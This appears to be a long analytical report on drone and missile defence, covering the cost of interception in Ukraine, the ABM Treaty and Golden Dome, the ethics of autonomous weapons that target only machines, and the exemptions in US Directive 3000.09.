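These figures leave out radars, pilots and launch crews. A dollar is also harder for Ukraine to find, because Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's. Relative to the size of each economy, stopping a Shahed costs Ukraine almost twice as much as building it costs Russia at the 60 percent rate, and nearly five times as much at the 24 percent rate, though foreign aid narrows the gap.

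Comparing the price of the interceptor with the price of the drone is also the wrong test for a single shot, because it ignores the value of what the drone would hit. A commander with one Patriot missile saves money by firing it at a Shahed heading for a 10-million-dollar transformer, but then has no Patriot left when a ballistic missile arrives. Over a long war, the relative prices of interceptors and drones matter more, because they determine which side runs out first.

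Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and in December and January its units received more than 1,500 a day. By February interceptors accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv. According to C4ISRNET, Russia responded by fitting some drones with rear-facing infrared lights to blind the interceptors' cameras, arming others with air-to-air missiles, and using foam and plywood decoys for about a third of each mass attack. If a decoy costs 5,000 dollars, Ukraine spends more to destroy it than Russia spent on it, even with interceptors that succeed 60 percent of the time.

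Some Russian drones now carry guns that fire nets at interceptors, according to Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones*. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster drones have cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, and that a Ukrainian maker is preparing to mass-produce a new interceptor that has already shot some down. Jamming has also encouraged the use of self-guided drones. So far, each successful defence has changed the attack without ending it. Federico Borsari, a defence analyst, said that cheap interceptors "realign the cost and scale equation" but warned against treating them as a complete answer, according to the Star Tribune's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful*.

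Even an arms race of this kind can help the defender. Jet engines and extra equipment presumably make each Russian drone more expensive, so Russia can afford fewer of them.

Ballistic missiles favour the attacker, and Russia's converted missiles increase that advantage. Only a few types of interceptor, chiefly the Patriot's PAC-3, can stop an RM-48U, and they are scarce. Justin Bronk, a RUSI researcher, told Euromaidan Press that defenders must either ignore such missiles and risk civilian deaths, or use up interceptors they need for more capable missiles. The United States makes about 550 of the latest PAC-3 interceptors a year. Shooting down 480 RM-48Us with one interceptor each would take 87 percent of that output, leaving about 70 for Iskanders and for all other countries. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre, reports that Russian strikes in early July 2026 killed 19 people in damaged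 apartment buildings, and that seven more died when a missile hit an ammunition depot among houses near Kyiv. A Ukrainian air force spokesman blamed a severe shortage of Patriot missiles.

### Why the superpowers limited their shields

No state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so each nuclear-armed state relies on deterrence by keeping enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return. Jervis pointed out that in this situation a missile aimed at the enemy's cities can be defensive, because it is useful mainly for retaliation, while protecting one's own cities from missiles can be offensive, because it takes away the enemy's ability to retaliate.

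A shield that does little against a full attack can still be valuable to a country that strikes first. Suppose one country has 400 warheads and its rival has a shield that can stop 30. If the country fires all its warheads, 370 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the warheads on the ground, only 40 remain, and the shield cuts the number that get through to 10.

The country without the shield will want to get 40 warheads through again. If it expects to lose 90 percent again, it needs 700 warheads instead of 400, so that 70 survive and 40 remain after the shield stops 30. It would therefore build 300 more warheads to overcome a shield that stops 30. It would need fewer if it hid warheads on submarines, because its rival could destroy fewer of them in a first strike, but it would still be responding to the shield.

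Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made a similar argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967. He said missile defence could set off an arms race and might even provoke a first strike on the country building it, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. Kosygin rejected the argument, but five years later the two countries signed the ABM Treaty. Its preamble describes limits on missile defence as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The U.S. Department of State gave the same rationale in explaining the treaty.

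The treaty forbade each side from defending its whole country. Each could have 100 interceptors around its capital and another 100 around a field of missile silos, until a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. Both kinds of site helped protect a government's ability to retaliate. The treaty also banned launchers that could rapidly reload, as well as sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, which a country could have spread quickly over its whole territory.

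It is uncertain how much the treaty achieved. Neither superpower built a national shield while it was in force, but both added thousands of nuclear warheads during the 1970s and 1980s. Limiting defences removed only one of the reasons for building more weapons. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later.

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the idea of a national shield in January 2025 with an executive order that led to the programme called Golden Dome. The order asked for protection against missiles of every type, from Russia and China as well as from smaller powers. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described the priority more narrowly in September 2026, as "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation,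 Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation means a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would join up existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed energy.

Guetlein puts the cost at 185 billion dollars over ten years, or 18.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated 1.2 trillion over twenty years, or 60 billion a year, for a system that would carry out the whole order. Much of the difference presumably reflects how much each plan would cover, but outsiders cannot compare the two designs in detail because the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office. Russia and China also have to guess at the Pentagon's design, and military planners usually err towards overestimating an opponent's defences.

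In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that the programme would increase the nuclear threat to the United States even if it never worked. In their view, rivals respond to what a shield might become, so a huge budget and an ambitious goal are enough to make them add warheads and build weapons that evade or attack the defence. Russia could do this quickly, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. *The right dome for America* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, also warns of an arms race and a nearly unaffordable cost.

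As evidence, Lamb and Grego cite Putin's 2018 statement that Russia was developing new delivery systems in response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The United States then had only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, while Russia had well over a thousand deployed warheads. Putin may therefore have been reacting to defences the United States could build later, as their argument predicts. He may also have wanted the weapons anyway and used the withdrawal to justify them. China's nuclear expansion is weaker evidence because it began years before the 2025 order, although earlier American defences may have encouraged it.

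Guetlein's narrower aims address part of the objection. Protecting leaders from a surprise strike resembles what the ABM Treaty allowed around a capital, and a shield sized for North Korea could not stop a full Russian attack. But a defence against a few dozen warheads is the kind that matters after a first strike. Russia and China would also see the space-based interceptors, which the treaty banned and the Space Force is now developing. Twelve contractors have passed their first ground tests, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

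Space-based interceptors raise a separate danger because they leave people very little time to decide whether to fire. They would hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning, which lasts roughly three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile. Within that time, satellites must detect the launch and the interceptor must reach the missile. Lamb and Grego warn that such a defence would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. A false alarm would be worse here than over a battlefield, because the system might fire at a rocket carrying a satellite, and the country that launched the rocket might take this for the start of an attack.

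The best argument for Golden Dome is that deterrence may fail. A leader may be reckless, or a single missile may be launched by accident, and a limited shield could then save a city. The argument is strongest for defence against a country with few missiles, where the shield has a realistic chance of working. Whether the benefit outweighs larger Russian and Chinese arsenals depends on how strongly those countries would respond, and the evidence since 2001 does not settle that.

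### Whether a shield makes its owner more restrained

Supporters of missile defence reply that it gives leaders time. If few citizens die, the public demands less revenge, and a government can choose a small response or none. Israel's use of Iron Dome is the longest record available for testing this argument.

Iron Dome's record is mixed because it eased the pressure on Israel to invade over rockets but did nothing about other threats. In November 2012, during eight days of rocket fire from Gaza, Israel called up tens of thousands of reservists but did not invade, and Israeli and American officials gave Iron Dome some of the credit. In July 2014 Iron Dome was again stopping most of the rockets it engaged, but Israel did invade, largely because fighters were using tunnels that no interceptor could block. More than 2,000 Palestinians died in that war.

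Two Iranian attacks on Israel in 2024 make a closer comparison. In April, defenders stopped nearly all of more than 300 drones and missiles. The United States urged Israel to treat this as a victory, and Israel replied with one small strike. In October, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles and dozens got through. Israel responded by sending waves of aircraft to attack air defences and missile factories. The larger response followed the less successful defence, which fits the argument for shields. But the October attack was also Iran's second, and by then Israel was fighting a wider war with Iran's ally Hezbollah, so the lower interception rate may not have caused the larger response.

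A defence that reduces the harm from an enemy's attack also makes it less dangerous to provoke one. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. Israel reported intercepting 86 percent of the ballistic missiles. Without that defence about seven times as many would have got through, and if deaths had risen in proportion, roughly 200 people would have died. The lower death toll reduced the pressure on Israel's leaders to escalate, and expecting fewer deaths had also made it easier for them to start the war.

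Nobody can show how Israel would have acted if it had expected 200 deaths. It bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, before Iron Dome existed, so it did not need Iron Dome to strike first. But those were single raids, and neither Iraq nor Syria responded with missiles. The 2025 war lasted twelve days, with repeated Iranian fire, and Israel would have found it much harder to sustain without interceptors.

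## The moral argument for machines that attack only machines

Drone defences may make a country more willing to go to war, but the people they protect still want the next drone stopped. When drones arrive faster than anyone can approve shots, a commander has to decide whether to let the machine fire by itself. Many people who object to machines killing people see much less wrong with machines destroying other machines. Whether they are right depends on who is inside, beside or underneath the target.

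### The bow, the arrow and the archer

John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, set out an early version of the argument in 2006, in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*. He began by pointing out that the armed forces could not afford large numbers of armed unmanned vehicles, because they kept an operator tied to each one to avoid killing someone by accident. He proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". An armed robot would find and destroy enemy weapons without human approval, but an operator would take over the controls for any attack on a person.

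The robot would first warn enemy soldiers that it was about to destroy their weapon, and might drive them away from it with a non-lethal device, such as a beam that heats the skin. It would then destroy the weapon, killing only soldiers who were still using it. It would also record its sensor data, in case an enemy tricked it into killing the wrong people.

Canning pointed out that the US Navy and Army already had weapons that chose their own targets, including the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile and the CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. Each attacked the bow or the arrow, he wrote, but not the archer. People might still die, but only "as a secondary consequence of going after the weapon of war".

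The examples differ more than the slogan suggests. Phalanx and Patriot mostly fire at missiles, which carry nobody. The CAPTOR mine was designed to attack submarines, which carry crews of dozens or more, and sinking a submarine usually kills its crew.

Canning's rule was stricter than the law. He quoted a US Air Force lawyer who said that there was often no legal difference between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it. Canning wanted to give the robot only half of that permission. If we narrow his argument further, to weapons with nobody aboard, and put protection in place of cost, it has four premises and a conclusion:

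1. A machine that selects and kills a person may wrong that person in a way that a machine destroying an object does not.
2. The machine can reliably recognise weapons that have nobody in them or beside them.
3. Stopping those weapons prevents much more harm than it causes.
4. Requiring a person to approve every shot would leave more people unprotected.
5. Therefore, people may let the machine select and stop those weapons without approving each shot.

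### Software that cancels a strike

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argued for "minimally-just" AI, a proposal related to Canning's but distinct from it, in which the AI can only stop an attack. People choose the target in the usual way. Software in the weapon then checks for things the planners did not expect, such as a Red Cross symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender, and cancels the strike if it detects one.

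Galliott and Scholz contrast this with the "ethical governor" of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, which would check whether each proposed lethal action complies with the laws of war, including proportionality. They expect a machine with a short list of fixed prohibitions to fail less often than one that reasons about everything the law permits.

Their proposal allows attacks on people, so it does not support Canning's conclusion. But it helps with the premise about recognition, because a system that fires only at empty machines needs a way to stop when the target turns out to be occupied. The American anti-drone laser that shuts off when it detects signals from passing aircraft already does something similar.

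An enemy could exploit such software by painting a red cross on a rocket launcher. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime, that the Red Cross could help to expose false sites, and that the software would react only to symbols the planners had not already considered. They also discuss altered images. One research team changed a stop sign so that an image classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign every time. A second team tested similar signs on software that first has to find the sign in a scene, and it made no errors.

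Galliott and Scholz treat cancelling a strike as the safe choice, which is usually right for a missile aimed at a building. In air defence, cancelling a shot can also kill people. If the software wrongly cancelled the shots at 5 percent of the drones in a raid of 500, 25 drones would fly on towards their targets. That may be acceptable near an air route, but it is harder to justify where the government has closed the airspace to civilian aircraft.

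### Dignity

*Programmed to Obey* (2025) notes that most writing on autonomous weapons is about whether they can comply with particular rules of IHL. The objection from dignity would apply even to a weapon that complied with all of them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because they have no morality and cannot die. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a decision to take a life requires human judgement, which nobody may hand to a machine. Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, suggested in 2016 that even enemies owe each other a kind of respect that a machine cannot show.

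*Is there a right to use military force below the threshold*, an article on a German military-ethics site, calls the argument from dignity "perhaps more rhetorical than substantial" because its supporters would first have to define dignity precisely.

We can judge a system that shoots down Shaheds without settling that dispute, because a drone has no dignity under any definition. Some firm opponents of autonomous weapons also distinguish between targeting people and targeting machines. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people, but only for strict limits on other autonomous weapons.

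Asaro's concern applies again when people live under the flight path. Shooting down a drone over a town puts residents at risk, and someone has to judge whether that risk is acceptable. A person can do this in advance, for example by allowing the system to fire over a reservoir but not over a hospital. The commander cannot identify the people at risk, but the same is true of most decisions about artillery. If nobody makes this judgement, the software's settings determine by default how much danger the residents face.

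### Responsibility and mistakes

Sparrow argued in 2007 that no one could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unexpectedly, its commander may have been unable to predict what it would do, and nobody can punish a machine. The same problem arises if an interceptor designed only for use against drones destroys an airliner.

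One answer is to hold responsible whoever decides where and when the system may act. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, reports that governments discussing autonomous weapons broadly agree that the law addresses people, so people must apply it. It describes such a weapon as one that senses, analyses and applies force inside an "envelope" of time and space, without human engagement. A commander who switches on a battery for ten minutes, over an area closed to other aircraft, knows roughly what it may hit and can fairly be held responsible for the result, but one who leaves it on for a week knows much less. Sparrow's gap therefore grows with the envelope, which armies can keep small.

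The hardest objection to answer is that these systems make mistakes. In 2003 a Patriot system killed two British airmen after misidentifying their Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind of target that Canning's rule allows. A rule of attacking "only machines" would not have saved them, since a Tornado is a machine. The rule has to allow attacks only on machines with nobody in them, and the sensors have to be able to distinguish those from occupied ones.

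Such an error probably does not violate dignity in Heyns's sense, because nobody gave the machine the power to kill those airmen. It is still a serious wrong if commanders knew friendly aircraft would cross the battery's path and left the automatic mode on.

### Deaths that people intend and deaths they foresee

Many moral philosophers distinguish between harm that someone intends and harm that they only foresee. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, permits an act with a bad side effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person does not intend the harm as an end or as a means, and the good is important enough to justify it. A common test is to ask whether the plan would have failed if the victims had survived. A machine has no intentions, so the test applies to the people who design and send it.

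| Case | Would the plan fail if the people survived? | How the doctrine treats the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| An interceptor breaks up an armed drone and the debris kills a resident | No | Foreseen |
| A jammer sends an armed drone off course into homes | No | Foreseen |
| A strike on a howitzer kills its crew, but the attacker only wants to silence the gun | No | Foreseen, though very likely |
| The attacker waits until the crew is beside the howitzer, because trained gunners are hard to replace | Yes | Intended |
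| A torpedo sinks a submarine and its crew drowns | Strictly speaking, no | Too closely tied to the sinking to separate |

The last row shows a known weakness of the test. The British philosopher Philippa Foot discussed it in 1967, using the example of explorers who free themselves from a cave by blowing up a man stuck in its mouth. They could say they meant only to remove him, not to kill him, but hardly anyone would accept that excuse. The captain who lays a mine for submarines is in much the same position.

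Killing the crew of a submarine or a gun may still be justified in war, since they are combatants. But Canning justified removing the operator on the grounds that the machine would not be choosing people. A machine that chooses howitzers with crews beside them is in effect choosing people, so an operator should approve the strike as if the crew were the target.

For drones, the deaths fall in the table's category that the doctrine can permit, but only if the good outweighs them. Suppose a defence fires 1,000 times in a year and each shot has a 1 in 500 chance of killing a resident. The commander should expect two deaths, and the chance of at least one is 86 percent, so such a death is foreseeable. But if one drone in ten would otherwise have killed somebody, the same shots prevent about 100 deaths.

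The American philosopher Michael Walzer added another condition in 1977. He argued that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them, even when this is harder or more dangerous for them. For air defence, that could mean placing crews further forward so that wrecks fall on fields, or using an expensive interceptor that destroys the warhead instead of a cheap one that may not.

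### Whether defenders have a duty to use them

The argument so far implies that commanders may use such systems. Some of the same reasons suggest a duty to use them, since a government owes its people protection and refusing to use an effective defence can lead to deaths.

In a hypothetical raid of 20 armed drones, the operator has time to approve only 12 shots. Every shot succeeds, and each drone that isn't engaged has a 50 percent chance of killing one person, so four people die on average if the operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode the system engages all 20, but it may also hit an airliner with 100 people on board. If the chance of that during the raid is below 4 percent, fewer people die on average in automatic mode. Many people think that killing passengers is worse than failing to save residents. If we count each passenger's death twice for that reason, the limit falls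 to 2 percent.

Closing the airspace would keep airliners out of the area. A government that leaves it open should not plead necessity when its system shoots down a passenger jet.

A duty might also cover enemy soldiers. In *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, Blum (2010) asked why the law lets armies kill enemy soldiers who are asleep, retreating or swimming in a lake. She proposed sparing soldiers who pose no real threat, and capturing or disabling the rest where feasible. She argued that sensors good enough to tell soldiers from civilians could also help tell dangerous soldiers from harmless ones. Armies with such sensors might therefore have stricter duties than armies without them.

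Blum admits that her rule would be expensive to apply, and that holding advanced armies to a higher standard might discourage others from buying more discriminating weapons.

Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, made the narrower claim that existing law, in the First Additional Protocol, already prohibits killing a combatant when this is manifestly unnecessary. In one example, a platoon finds an enemy fighter at the bottom of a well who has a handgun but no food or rope. The soldiers are in no hurry, but they drop three grenades down the well. Goodman held that an army should not wound enemies it can put out of action by capturing them, or kill those it can put out of action by wounding them.

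Other lawyers strongly disagree. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) argues that the law allows lethal force as a first resort against identified enemy fighters until they surrender or are captured or disabled. *Wound, capture, or kill* (Schmitt, 2013) calls the duty a "purported obligation". The dispute is partly about what governments agreed while negotiating the Protocol in the 1970s. Goodman found documents that he thinks earlier scholars neglected, and Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, asked in the title of a reply whether this was "Revisionist History" (International Law Reporter's *Ohlin* (2013)).

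Neither Goodman's reading nor Blum's proposal would do much to protect the soldiers who operate the weapons these systems target. A gun crew that can fire again in a minute is a threat, so killing its members is not manifestly unnecessary. Similarly, defenders can shoot down a drone or attack its pilot, and an army that misses many drones has a strong military reason to attack the pilot. Blum's test would start to protect pilots only if shooting down drones worked about as well as killing the people who launch them, which better defences could make more likely.

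### What the word "non-lethal" can hide

In October 2002 Chechen attackers took about 830 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a gas, probably related to the opioid fentanyl, to knock everyone out before storming the building. According to Fidler (2005), in *The meaning of Moscow*, the gas killed about 130 hostages, or 16 percent. That is more than twice the death rate from chemical weapons on the battlefields of the First World War.

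Koplow (2005), in *Tangled up in Khaki and Blue*, reports that an American advisory panel had proposed calling a weapon non-lethal only if it killed no more than 0.5 percent of the people it was used on. By that standard, a non-lethal gas in the theatre could have killed at most about four people.

Supporters of such weapons could still claim a partial success because hundreds of hostages survived and, in Fidler's account of their case, an assault with guns alone would have saved fewer. But the Russian forces also killed all of the captors, including those the gas had incapacitated. Sceptics had warned that non-lethal weapons could act as "force multipliers" for lethal ones, and this was an example, because the gas made the captors easier to shoot as well as easier to capture.

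Jamming that helps bombers through air defences, as over Iran in 2025, multiplies force in the same way.

Koplow's other main concern is that people use force more readily when they think it is harmless. He cites a study of police in Orange County, Florida, who used batons and pepper spray much less after they received tasers, but whose total use of force rose by 58 percent. The study is about police and suspects, not armies and drones, but something similar may have happened near El Paso, where border officers fired a laser at what may have been a party balloon. It is hard to imagine them firing a missile so close to an airport at something they had not identified.

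He also worries that governments will intervene abroad more often if they expect little bloodshed, and that torturers will welcome devices that cause pain without leaving marks. He nevertheless gives non-lethal weapons a cautious "green light" and wants much more research on them. Critics need to compare each device with what its owner would otherwise use, which is sometimes a bomb. Stanford Law School's *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons* notes the strange result that the Biological Weapons Convention forbids making an enemy army ill but leaves countries free to bomb it. The Moscow deaths are part of the case for such bans, since nobody could control how much gas each hostage breathed. Fidler adds that relaxing the treaties could help other countries develop deadlier agents.

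Fidler also identifies an inconsistency among supporters of non-lethal weapons. If these weapons are morally better, armies would seem to have a moral duty to try them first. Supporters reply that the law contains no such duty, which is true but does not answer the moral question. Koplow expects the law to move towards requiring the less deadly option when it works equally well.

These criticisms weaken the label much more than they weaken the case for machines that attack machines, which never required weapons that are harmless to people. A PAC-3 missile would kill anyone it hit, but it can satisfy all four premises when it destroys an incoming ballistic missile. The argument does not cover the Moscow gas, which was meant to spare lives but was used on people.

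### When the argument succeeds

The argument justifies automatic fire only when nobody is normally inside or beside the target and the sensors can tell it from anything nearby with people in it. A named person must decide in advance where, when and over whose homes the system may fire, and must be able to stop it. The expected harm to bystanders must be far smaller than the harm prevented, and there must be no safer method that works as well. Waiting for an operator's approval must also lead to deaths, because otherwise there is no reason to give up that check.

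| System and setting | Does the argument justify automatic fire? | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a missile attacking a ship at sea | Yes | Nobody is aboard the missile, and the crew has only seconds |
| Interceptor drones against a mass raid, in closed airspace and over farmland | Yes, if tests show that they rarely follow the wrong object | Operators cannot approve shots fast enough, and few people are at risk |
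| The same interceptors in airspace open to civilian flights | No | A light aircraft may look like a drone until the last seconds |
| Patriot while friendly aircraft are returning | No | The system may classify a crewed aircraft as a missile |
| Anti-drone laser near an airport | Not yet | The shut-off protects aircraft that transmit signals, but does not check whether the target is hostile |
| Satellite jamming over a whole region | Rarely | Nobody can say in advance which aircraft and ships it will affect |
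| Phalanx against small boats | No | People are aboard |
| Counter-battery fire | No | Crews work beside the guns, and the radar cannot see who lives nearby |

Phalanx and the interceptor drones each appear twice, with different answers, because permission to fire automatically depends on the situation as well as the weapon. Patriot's permission can expire within minutes, when the raid ends and the fighters head home, so someone must watch for that moment and be ready to switch off the automatic mode.

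## National rules and company limits

Governments and AI companies also tend to treat systems aimed at weapons more leniently than systems aimed at people, but few of their rules depend on whether anyone is inside the target. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, the United States published the first detailed national policy on them in 2012. That policy, Directive 3000.09, determines which systems need approval from senior officials.

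### Two rounds of approval

The Department of Defense's 2023 version of the directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

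In the first round, the officials check that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement, keeps engagements within the time and area commanders intend, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. In the second, they check how the weapon performed in realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures, and whether engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon in both rounds.

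An approved system needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This is the main American safeguard against quietly converting a defensive system for attack. An autonomous interceptor approved for use against drones would need another review before it could select trucks as targets. Exempt systems never went through this approval, so the directive relies on regional commanders to get permission before using or modifying them outside the exemption.

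The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive exempted the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exemption, but another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

It is unclear how often the senior review process has been used. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no programme had met the conditions for review or that officials had waived it. An official who briefed Human Rights Watch and other groups in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons.

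Congress has since used the defence act for 2026 to require notification of waivers (AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*). These notifications will reveal little about counter-weapon systems, because most of those systems are exempt and need no waiver.

### Who is exempt

The directive does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, so an interceptor drone whose operator picks each target is exempt. It also exempts three uses of autonomous weapons, all against materiel targets.

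| Exempt use | Must an operator supervise? | Other limits | Change since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending bases with people in them, and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles | Yes | Local defence, to intercept attacks that are time-critical or come in large numbers | The weapon may now be somewhere other than the base it defends |
| Defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations | Yes | None | New in 2023 |
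| Applying non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No | Must follow the directive on non-lethal weapons | The example "some forms of electronic attack" is gone |

A system exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing, operator training and legal review. The armed services must also record, before development and again before fielding, that the system qualifies for an exemption. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, called this step a box to tick that helps stop weapons from slipping past review (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

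The exemption for bases and crewed platforms covers systems such as Phalanx and Patriot. The 2012 version was written on the assumption that people would be beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version also allows "networked defense", in which a weapon in one place protects a base in another.

Breaking Defense concluded that a supervised weapon could still fire if the network failed and its remote operator could no longer see what it was doing. The directive's glossary supports that reading, because it requires a design that lets operators intervene but not a working link at the moment of firing. However, a more general rule requires a system that cannot keep an engagement within the commander's intended limits to end it or get further input from an operator. The update could settle the matter by stating what a supervised weapon must do when it loses contact with its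 operator.

The exemption also covers objects with people in them, because neither version of its wording excludes them. The 2012 version allowed supervised systems to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 version allowed them to select "materiel targets". Scharre considers the two equivalent. Phalanx could therefore engage a crewed boat automatically without senior review if the boat was attacking the ship. The Navy keeps an operator in control in that case, but the exemption does not require it.

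### Defending a robot

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is the looser of the two that require supervision. Scharre noticed that it lacks the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. It also lacks the words "local" and "intercept". The 2012 version required senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship, but the current version does not.

The missing words matter for counter-battery fire. Suppose that a supervised system automatically located and shelled howitzers. If it protected a camp full of soldiers, it would probably need senior review, because striking a gun 20 kilometres away is hardly local defence and doesn't intercept anything. If it protected a robot supply truck, it could arguably skip the review, because a howitzer is a materiel target and the system would be defending an uncrewed vehicle. The shells would kill the gun crew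 in either case. The wording therefore gives more freedom to defend a truck than to defend people, though the Pentagon may never intend such a use.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, made a similar objection when the text appeared. He told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval as long as it did not target people, even though tanks usually have people inside.

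The moral case for automatic fire depends on having nobody inside or beside the target. A robot dog's cannon fails that condition, even though the law of war and the rules of engagement would still apply under the exemption and an operator would be watching. Saving a machine is also a weak reason to give up human approval, since waiting for an operator would mean losing a robot and not a life. The argument for the exemption is stronger where the uncrewed vessel carries missiles or radar that protect a city or a fleet.

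### Do jammers qualify for the non-lethal exemption?

The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force seems to fit jammers well. It is the only exemption for autonomous weapons that does not require operator supervision, and it is not limited to defence. A jammer that picked its own targets while flying ahead of a bombing raid could therefore qualify.

However, the exemption applies only to force used "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E, the Department of Defense policy on non-lethal weapons, and that directive excludes jamming and deception. As amended in 2018, it also excludes interference and intrusion, so spoofing and taking over a drone's controls seem to fall outside it too. How the exemption and these exclusions fit together is open to interpretation.

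On a strict reading, a jammer cannot act in accordance with a directive that does not apply to it, so an autonomous jammer would need senior review unless it qualified for another exemption. A supervised jammer defending a base against a drone raid would be exempt as base defence. The strict reading would therefore mainly affect jammers that work unsupervised or support an attack.

On a loose reading, a jammer complies with Directive 3000.03E because nothing in that directive restricts it. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons gives this reading some support. It named "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of exempt force, so its drafters evidently meant to include at least some jammers. The 2023 version dropped the example without explanation. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office responsible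 for the policy, called the update "not a major policy change", which suggests that the deletion was not meant to narrow the exemption.

Directive 3000.03E requires developers to study a weapon's effects on people before anyone uses it in operations. Under the loose reading, an autonomous jammer would need neither that study nor the senior review, though it can reach further beyond its target than almost any other counter-weapon system. It would still need testing, a legal review and permission to use the radio spectrum. An update to Directive 3000.09 could close the gap by naming electronic warfare in the exemption and attaching conditions, such as supervision and limits on the area and frequencies affected.

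A laser that burns through a drone is not a non-lethal weapon, so it does not fit the exemption either. An automatic one would need to qualify as supervised defence or go to senior review. High-power microwaves are not on the list of excluded capabilities, so a microwave weapon that only restarts a drone's computer might qualify for the exemption, but one that destroys its circuits probably would not.

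### Arguments over the 2023 text

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not prohibit any autonomous weapon, including one that targets people. It also points out that the 2012 version sought to "ensure" that systems worked as intended, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre agrees that this is a softer requirement. The newer wording may be more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it also makes the standard easier to meet.

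In 2012, "unintended engagement" meant force that damaged people or objects that operators had not meant to target. In 2023, the definition changed to force used against such people or objects. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording covers a weapon that picks the wrong target but not one that hits the right target and harms people nearby. On that reading, if an interceptor destroys a drone and the wreckage falls on a house, the damage would not count as an unintended engagement.

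The concern is reasonable but overstated. The 2023 definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so it covers harm from debris that exceeds those limits. A Pentagon official told the organisation that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

Human Rights Watch accepts that an exemption for defence against materiel targets "may be legitimate", but it wrongly describes the exempt defences as semi-autonomous. The exemption matters because they are supervised autonomous systems. Human Rights Watch mainly calls for prohibitions on weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and for more openness about reviews and waivers.

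Supporters of the 2023 version mostly defend its clarity. Scharre told Breaking Defense that officials under the old directive did not know whom to approach or how to start a review. The new version added a flow chart and a working group to advise them. It also required weapons to operate within a limited area and time. Scharre interprets this as ruling out systems with no such limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association agreed that the changes made approval easier, and thought they were meant to encourage project managers to go ahead.

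Clear procedures can make officials more careful and also help them approve more weapons, so Scharre and Klare may both be right. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch added that the directive does nothing to limit the spread of autonomous weapons. Foreign sales go through a separate approval process, and a buyer does not have to follow the conditions that exempted a system when the United States used it.

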